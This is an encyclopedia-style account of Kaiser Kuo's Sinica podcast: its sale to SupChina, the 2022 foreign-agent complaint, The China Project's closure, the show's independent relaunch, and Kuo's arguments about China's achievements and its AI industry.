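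However, Kuo's sympathy for Baidu outlasted his employment there. After he left, Chinese internet users and state media attacked the company for poor supervision of the medical advertisements it sold, and the authorities formed a task force to investigate. Kuo said on another podcast that the anger was "out of proportion with Baidu's crime", according to a TechNode report that the China Speakers Bureau reproduced. He no longer depended on Baidu for a salary, so he probably believed it. But a sincere belief can influence a host's choice of subjects and questions as much as an employer's instructions can. The 2011 episode shows that guests could challenge him about Baidu when the company was already in the news, but not whether he passed over stories that weren't in the news.

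### The sale to SupChina

In 2016 SupChina, a New York start-up that then produced a single newsletter, acquired Sinica. SupChina's founder, Anla Cheng, was a Chinese American who had made her career investing in China. Kuo says that after six years the podcast had an audience and could attract prominent guests, which made it a useful partner for a company that wanted to become a major source of news about China.

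According to the Holmes Report, Baidu offered Kuo a transfer to its Silicon Valley office. He turned it down and began working full-time on the podcast, until then a "passion project", as he called it. He and his family settled in the Raleigh-Durham-Chapel Hill area of North Carolina. The Holmes Report says that the sale prompted the move, but Kuo told the South China Morning Post that they had been very happy in Beijing and left only so that the children could have an American education. Both accounts could be true if the family already wanted to leave and the sale gave him a job in the United States. But Baidu's offer would also have taken him there, so the sale changed only the work he would do.

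Goldkorn joined SupChina too, leaving the Financial Times, which had bought Danwei in 2013. He edited the website and newsletter while Kuo took charge of podcasts. Kuo promised listeners a tighter and "slightly more polished" show.

SupChina built a podcast network around Sinica. By 2019 it included a business briefing made with the Chinese news group Caixin, ChinaEconTalk, NüVoices, TechBuzz China and Middle Earth, according to Podcast Brunch Club's *Kaiser Kuo, co-host of the Sinica podcast*. In 2022, shortly before it became The China Project, the company counted ten shows and more than 200 podcast episodes a year. It also had six newsletters, annual conferences and a database on Chinese companies, and said it reached more than two million people a month.

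SupChina became The China Project on September 1, 2022. The Rebooting Show's *The China Project’s pivot to B2B and subscriptions* (2023) dates the change to July, but Goldkorn's *Editor’s Note for Wednesday, July 27, 2022* puts it five weeks away. The company said that "SupChina", a play on "what's up", had suited a newsletter for enthusiasts, but that a trade war and a pandemic had since made the subject too serious for the name. Its announcement described the company as neither pro-China nor anti-China.

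### The complaint of 2022

People in both countries disputed that description. China had blocked the website in July 2018. In 2022 an article about Chinese social media comments on the war in Ukraine angered nationalists, and Global Times, a state-run tabloid, called the company a "West-backed anti-China organization". China's internet regulator promoted claims that the company took money from the financier George Soros and the National Endowment for Democracy, an American body funded by Congress, according to The China Project's *A response to baseless allegations* (2022).

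The American accusation came from Shannon Van Sant, who had worked for Chinese state television from 2006 to 2008 and later for the American broadcaster PBS. SupChina hired her as business editor in April 2020 and fired her that June. On October 21, 2022, her lawyers sent a complaint and her 11-page sworn declaration to the Department of Justice, the Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress. The main account is Ben Smith's *A former employee's complaint prompts Republican calls to investigate The China Project* (2022), published by the news site Semafor.

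Van Sant said her editors had resisted her wish to write more about human rights abuses, and that Cheng had told her to promote a book by Peter Walker, an American consultant whom Chinese state media liked. She also said that Cheng had spoken to the China Association for Science and Technology, an official body in Beijing, and then told staff that a Chinese scientist was being wrongly investigated in the United States and that "we have to protect him". The declaration's other main subject was Clarence Kwan, an investor in the company who had been a director of the China Overseas Exchange Association, which later became part of an organisation tied to the United Front, the Communist Party's system for winning influence outside its own ranks. None of these four allegations concerned Kuo or his podcasts.

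Her lawyers argued that there was a "reasonable belief" that the company was acting as a foreign agent. Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Chris Smith, both Republicans, said it should at least have to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who work for foreign interests in the United States to disclose that work. Registration would not have closed the company, but it would have put it in the same category as Xinhua, China's state news agency.

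Goldkorn denied that the company had ever taken direction from the party. He said it had hired Van Sant to cover business, had let her write about human rights anyway, and had fired her for poor performance. He wrote that it had published one of the first comprehensive guides to the internment camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and that almost every day it covered other subjects that Beijing censors. He called the complaint racist, because Cheng and half the staff were of Asian descent. The company's lawyers sent Semafor a 12-page letter demanding a retraction.

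Some of the company's answers were better than others. On Walker, Goldkorn produced an email in which Cheng hoped that coverage would lead Walker to help the company find donors and readers. The email made propaganda a less likely motive, but it also showed that the founder had asked an editor for publicity in return for help with fundraising. Goldkorn said they never published the interview. On the scientist, the subject was legitimate whoever had suggested it, and Goldkorn pointed out that the company had long covered wrongful prosecutions under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against espionage that had since ended.

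The lawyers said that Kwan's role in the association amounted to two trips, in 2013 and 2014, and ended before he invested in SupChina or joined its board. He bought $150,000 of SupChina's notes in September 2016 and became a director of the company in May 2017. Lenczycki (2022), in *U.S. Media Outlet Has Extensive Partnerships*, found archived pages of the association's website that listed him as a director for two terms running from 2013 to 2021, which contradicts the lawyers' dates. Kwan had told Semafor that the title was honorary, with no pay or duties. The pages do not prove that he did anything for the association, since an association might keep an inactive honorary director on its list for years.

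Lenczycki, who writes for the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, also reported that more than 20 organisations possibly led by party members or people in influence groups had sponsored the company or worked with it. Lenczycki hedged much of that count with "may have" and "appears". A better-supported example is the China-United States Exchange Foundation, a Hong Kong body registered as a foreign agent in Washington, which sponsored a film screening in 2021. The company's published manifesto said it took no money from any organisation affiliated with any government, which is hard to reconcile with the sponsorship unless the company regarded the foundation as private.

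Sponsorship does not prove control, and Ben Smith judged that the declaration contained no strong evidence of a Chinese government role in the company. Lenczycki acknowledged that Van Sant had supplied no documents for the links she alleged. James Palmer, an editor at Foreign Policy who had criticised the company's coverage of human rights, told Semafor that Cheng was trying to buy her way into "the system's good graces". But he saw no evidence for the foreign-agent charge and called the company "a legitimate part of the debate".

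No public finding against the company is known to have followed. Chris Smith told Lenczycki that investigating Chinese influence operations would be a priority once Republicans controlled the House of Representatives, which they did from January 2023. But when the company closed that November, Lenczycki (2023) reported only the original complaint and the calls for registration.

### The closure

The China Project announced on November 6, 2023, that it was shutting down. In a letter titled *Some sad news*, Goldkorn, Kuo, Cheng and the chief executive, Bob Guterma, wrote that a source of funding they had counted on had fallen through that week. Accusations in the United States and China that the company was secretly working for the other country's government had brought "enormous legal costs" and, "far worse", had made it harder to attract investors, advertisers and sponsors. Subscriptions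 were growing but could not yet support the company. It had just held its most successful conference, in New York, and launched a new version of its database.

Headlines focused on the politics. Hale (2023) reported the closure for Al Jazeera in *‘The China Project’ media shuts, blaming ‘politically-motivated attacks’*. Wang, Han and Patrick presented it as a sign of how difficult neutrality had become in *US media outlet The China Project to close over lack of funds*. The Independent's *The China Project* covered both the accusations and the company's finances, but mistakenly said the company had launched Sinica, which was six years old when SupChina bought it.

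Guterma put more weight on the economy. In the Reuters report *‘The China Project’ media company shuts due to funding problem*, he told Pollard that investor interest had fallen sharply over the previous six months because of "economic and geopolitical headwinds", and that the company could no longer sustain its size. He denied that it had a "business model problem", but after seven years it needed new investment to cover its costs, which is a business model problem by most definitions.

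The company had also been short of money before the American accusations became public. In the same article that disclosed Van Sant's complaint, Ben Smith reported that advertising had fallen and that the company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission showed it was running out of cash. The complaint cannot have caused the shortage, though the lawyers' bills must have made it worse.

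On X the day after the announcement, Kuo blamed the legal costs on hostility to China in Washington. "Just as importantly", he wrote, Chinese companies and others with business in China had been reluctant to sponsor the company because of its reporting on Xinjiang. Van Sant had alleged that Goldkorn told her the regular Xinjiang column began as a way to calm a controversy over Cheng's 2018 suggestion that the world might be misreading China's motives there. Even if the column began that way, the company kept up coverage that Beijing detested and, by Kuo's account, lost sponsors over it, when an agent of the Chinese government would have had good reason to stop.

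William Nee of the advocacy group China Human Rights Defenders was among those who praised the company after the announcement. He commended its breadth and its "humanitarian spirit of empathy", Hale reported. The company had already begun legal proceedings to wind itself up, and it told readers in its letter that some of its projects might survive.

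## How has Sinica continued since 2023, and what part does AI play in it?

Sinica continued after The China Project closed. Kuo relaunched it as an independent weekly show in February 2024, after a three-month break. In his notice to listeners, *And I'm back! Miss me?*, he said he had been determined to keep publishing the show despite his "utter lack of entrepreneurial spirit".

His first guest was Goldkorn, whom Sinica now called its "former co-host". They talked for nearly an hour and a half about the Beijing they had known and why it had changed. Goldkorn did not return as a regular. He was thinking of leaving China-focused media, where he had worked since the 1990s, so Kuo became the only permanent host.

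Kuo kept the show's name and much of its archive but did not explain on what terms. The podcast app Castbox listed 542 episodes in April 2026, and the directory Radoxo listed 551 at the start of June. Weekly episodes since the relaunch would account for only about 120 of those, so the feed must include several hundred older ones.

### Sponsors and subscribers

The first money came from the Center for East Asian Studies at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, where Kuo had lectured in April 2023. David Fields of the center offered to sponsor the show after The China Project closed. According to the university's *CEAS Helps Sinica Bring “More Light and Less Heat” to Conversations* (2024), the funding would keep the podcast going for at least another year. Kuo said he might not have been able to bring the show back without it. He was still thanking the center at the start of episodes in April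 2026.

The podcast is free, but paying subscribers to sinicapodcast.com, which runs on Substack, also get full transcripts, essays, and other writers' columns and podcasts. Kuo regularly asks universities, companies and think tanks for support too. In one appeal, he addressed institutions whose "Title VI grant has not been completely cut". Title VI is the federal programme that funds university centres specialising in foreign regions, a category that includes the Wisconsin center. By July 2026 he was telling listeners that subscriptions supported the show, and his opening remarks that month did not mention Wisconsin.

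This arrangement spares Kuo some of the pressures he blamed for the closure of The China Project. A show with one host doesn't need investors, and it can manage without Chinese corporate sponsors who dislike coverage of Xinjiang. But he depends on readers' goodwill and on university budgets, which Washington can cut.

According to the Wisconsin announcement, Sinica averaged one million listeners a year over the previous six years. That is about 20,000 per weekly episode, so the figure is probably a count of downloads, with regular listeners counted many times.

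### A small network, run from Beijing

At the relaunch, Kuo promised to write a weekly essay for subscribers. He also took over publishing "This Week in China's History", a column that the historian James Carter had written for The China Project for more than three years, and began recording audio versions of it. Carter picks an anniversary and tells the story behind it. In October 2026 his subjects were a 1929 riot over Beijing's streetcars and the Battle of Guningtou, in which Nationalist troops stopped a Communist landing on an island off the mainland in 1949.

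Other contributors have since joined, so Kuo now runs a smaller version of the podcast network that SupChina built around his show. The contributors include Andrew Methven, who explains a Chinese phrase each week; Eric Olander, who covers China's dealings with the developing world; and the consultancy Trivium China, which has a podcast on China's economy and policy. Of the 12 items that Sinica posted between October 14 and 29, 2026, only two were Kuo's, an interview with Tim Clissold and its transcript. Clissold discussed a campaign for an A-level (an English school-leaving qualification) in Chinese civilisation.

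Kuo also appears to live mainly in Beijing again, ten years after he left. When Kuo (2025) recorded an episode there that summer, he said he hoped to be spending most of his time in the city by the end of the year. In April 2026 he introduced *The AI Race Reconsidered* (2026) from a "nearly empty" house in Chapel Hill that he was about to put up for sale. He recorded the July and October episodes described here in Beijing.

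Interviews are only part of Kuo's work. During the break between publishers, he started translating *Outline History of Modern China*, the last book by his grandfather, the historian Kuo Ting-yee, and looked for an academic press to publish it. By October 2025 he was also a professor-at-large at NYU Shanghai. Georgetown University listed him as a speaker for an event on March 30, 2026. *US-China balance on the edge* (Tuinstra, 2026) includes a video of him discussing relations between the two countries at the Asia Society in Hong Kong.

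### "The Great Reckoning"

Kuo's most discussed essay of these years, *The Great Reckoning*, came out in The Ideas Letter in October 2025 and makes his most favourable case for China's achievements. In Sinica's *New Essay at The Ideas Letter*, he told subscribers that the magazine belongs to the Open Society Foundations, which George Soros founded. Three years earlier, China's internet regulator had promoted claims that Soros was funding The China Project.

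He argues that Westerners, especially Americans, still describe China as "rising" or "catching up" when it already leads much of the world's economic and technological development. Since the early 1980s, nearly 800 million Chinese people have escaped extreme poverty, about three-quarters of the worldwide reduction. China emits the most carbon of any country, but it also installs more solar and wind power each year than all other countries combined.

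To explain why this is hard to accept, Kuo uses an idea from Joseph Levenson, an American historian of China. Levenson held that a civilisation is stable while its people's inherited beliefs agree with what they can see to be true. In nineteenth-century China the two stopped agreeing, because Confucian certainty about the country's superiority could not account for Western gunboats. Kuo thinks the same thing is now happening to Americans, who had assumed that lasting prosperity and real innovation required liberal democracy.

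He adds that a government's legitimacy depends more and more, "though by no means exclusively", on what it delivers. He now wants Westerners to measure their own institutions against China's results. This goes well beyond his 2019 case for cognitive empathy, in which he wanted them to understand how the world looked from China.

Kuo chose to leave out censorship, detention and the pressure on ethnic and religious minorities. He thinks Western writers recite these issues to avoid a real comparison, though he does not call them trivial. He also says he is not recommending China's system and doesn't know what policies should follow from his argument.

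The omission weakens the comparison, because part of the progress Kuo cites was recovery from a disaster that the Communist Party's own policies had caused. He notes that life expectancy in China rose from 33 in 1960 to 78 in 2023, but 1960 was at the height of the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's forced drive to industrialise. The long-term improvement is still enormous from any starting point.

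In *Scale Is Not a System*, a reply in the Made in China Journal, Messingschlager (2025) agrees that a reckoning is due but argues that performance alone is not enough to make a government legitimate. Support that depends on results can fade when growth slows. Officials judged by results also have a reason to inflate statistics and hide debts. A government needs accurate information to correct its mistakes, and it gets less when it uses censorship and punishes dissenting experts. Courts, opposition parties and open debate slow a democracy down, but they also help reveal what has gone wrong.

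Messingschlager applies the same reasoning to Kuo's best example, China's new solar and wind farms. They cut emissions only if the grid can store, move and use their power, and China has kept approving coal plants while building these farms.

The point about information damages Kuo's argument most, and his own 2010 account of Chinese censorship supports it. People judging the government's performance cannot consider failures they are unable to read about.

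Brian Hioe had raised a related objection in the online magazine New Bloom in February 2025. He was responding to an earlier essay by Kuo that contrasted Western legitimacy through elections with Chinese legitimacy through performance. Hioe (2025), crediting Henry Gao, argued that the Communist Party ultimately decides whether it has performed well. He also accused Kuo of choosing convenient examples. Kuo had described young Chinese as generally supportive of their political system and found signs of disillusion in America, but had not mentioned the White Paper protests in China, young people who "lie flat" and refuse to compete, or those who emigrate in search of freer lives. Hioe's examples were selective too. To refute Kuo's remark that many Southeast Asian countries maintain democratic practices, he listed six that do so badly or not at all, but left out Indonesia, the largest.

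Kuo can fairly reply to Messingschlager that he never called authoritarian rule superior. But he does write of China, "The system has worked. It has delivered." Since he credits the system with the results, he has to discuss its harms alongside them.

Messingschlager also objects to Kuo's habit of explaining disagreement as denial or wounded pride. Someone can worry about depending on Chinese supply chains, or about human rights, without being in denial about China's success.

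Kuo seems less settled than the essay's tone suggests. Answering questions at a London event, he said he still considered himself a liberal, but that his views were changing as his emotional commitments clashed with what he saw (King's College London, *Kaiser Kuo's challenge to the Western mindset*, 2025).

### The case for Chinese AI

"The Great Reckoning" describes China as leaping ahead in several fields, including AI. Kuo had made that case for AI four months earlier in the World Economic Forum's *Why China’s AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise* (2025). In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that performed about as well as leading American ones and had reportedly cost far less to train. Kuo argued that anyone who had looked closely at China should have expected something like it.

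His explanation starts with a 2017 government plan that made AI a national priority. Universities then trained researchers and produced start-ups such as Zhipu AI, state funds paid for computing infrastructure, and private companies competed fiercely. Kuo describes how closely these groups worked together in a passage that the China Speakers Bureau reposted. He concedes that this alignment can encourage groupthink and that politics limits what researchers can do with sensitive content.

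DeepSeek, Kuo's most prominent example, fits this explanation less well than Zhipu does, because it grew out of High-Flyer, a private hedge fund, rather than a university laboratory or a state programme. Kuo also calls China's progress "all but inevitable", but he has the benefit of hindsight. In November 2008 he called local innovation in the Chinese internet industry "the rare exception".

The article also discusses American export controls, which from October 2022 barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips. Kuo accepts that the controls widened the gap in computing power at first, but argues that they pushed engineers to do more with less computing power and made the industry more self-reliant. DeepSeek, for instance, adopted designs that use only part of a model for each piece of text.

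The evidence is good for greater efficiency but thinner for self-reliance. Kuo himself says that DeepSeek trained R1 on about 2,000 chips from the American company Nvidia, and that High-Flyer had stockpiled tens of thousands more before the restrictions. He also gives R1's training cost as $5.6 million. But DeepSeek published that figure for V3, the model it built R1 on, and counted only the final training run, not the earlier research.

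Kuo disagrees with Jeffrey Ding, a scholar who argues that countries gain power from a new technology by spreading it through the whole economy, and that China is comparatively weak at this. Kuo accepts the first claim but considers Ding's measure too narrow, since it counts institutions with researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. He points to how fast China adopted mobile payments, high-speed rail and industrial robots. The robots are his best example because the state built the railways and a few large companies spread mobile payments, so neither shows that thousands of ordinary businesses can learn to use a new technology.

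He attributes part of China's success to culture. He writes that Chinese society is still in a "Star Trek" phase, in which people expect technology to improve their lives, while Westerners increasingly think in terms of *Black Mirror*, the British television series about technology going wrong. He cites no surveys to support this contrast. He discussed similar themes that year on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast and in the Asia Society's *How We Talk About China, with Kaiser Kuo*.

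Kuo bases some of his authority on his time at Baidu, where he says he worked closely with Andrew Ng "from about 2013 to 2016". Ng did not join the company until May 2014, and Kuo's job there was in communications.

### AI on the podcast

On the podcast, Kuo leaves most of the technical analysis to his guests. For the 2025 episode on the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he invited Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant who had just attended the conference, and Ryan Cunningham, an investor and former colleague of Ng's. Kuo asked which parts of China's AI strategy were real and which were rhetoric. He said he was optimistic about a possible shift in China's relations with the United States.

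Triolo returned in July 2026 with Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology law, for Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026). Xi Jinping had just made his longest public statement on AI at the conference, and Kuo said he was struck that Xi had credited the United States as the birthplace of the field. Kuo called Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, "a genuinely notable release", but noted that the favourable test results were Moonshot's own and said he would leave it to others to claim that the gap had closed.

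The conversation then turned to reported plans in Washington to keep Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, out of the American market. The episode's outline covers the legal tools under consideration and "why none of the tools actually fit the problem". Kuo introduced both guests as close friends, and nothing in the outline suggests that anyone argued for the restrictions.

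That month a partner show covered constraints on the Chinese side. Polk and his Trivium colleague Kendra Schaefer discussed reported talks between China's commerce ministry and AI companies about export controls, which could change how the companies release their models. In his 2025 article, Kuo had relied on Schaefer for the claim that China was in many respects ahead of the West in regulating AI. His main evidence was a public register of models whose developers must disclose their training data and safety measures. That system is only partly a safety regime, because it also enforces political limits on the models' output.

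Kuo himself has said little about AI safety. In the 2025 article he warned that optimism can be reckless when companies release powerful models without adequate safeguards, but he mentioned existential risk only as one of the fears shaping Western debate. A year later that fear seemed less distinctly Western. Xi had called for measures to "forestall loss of control", a phrase Kuo said had been "rattling around in my head ever since". Sacks and Triolo discussed how Chinese safety researchers had shifted their attention from bias and faked videos to weapons of mass destruction and systems that escape human control. They also considered the official AI talks the two governments planned for that September, and whether the prospect of AI improving itself made the talks a last good chance to agree on safeguards.
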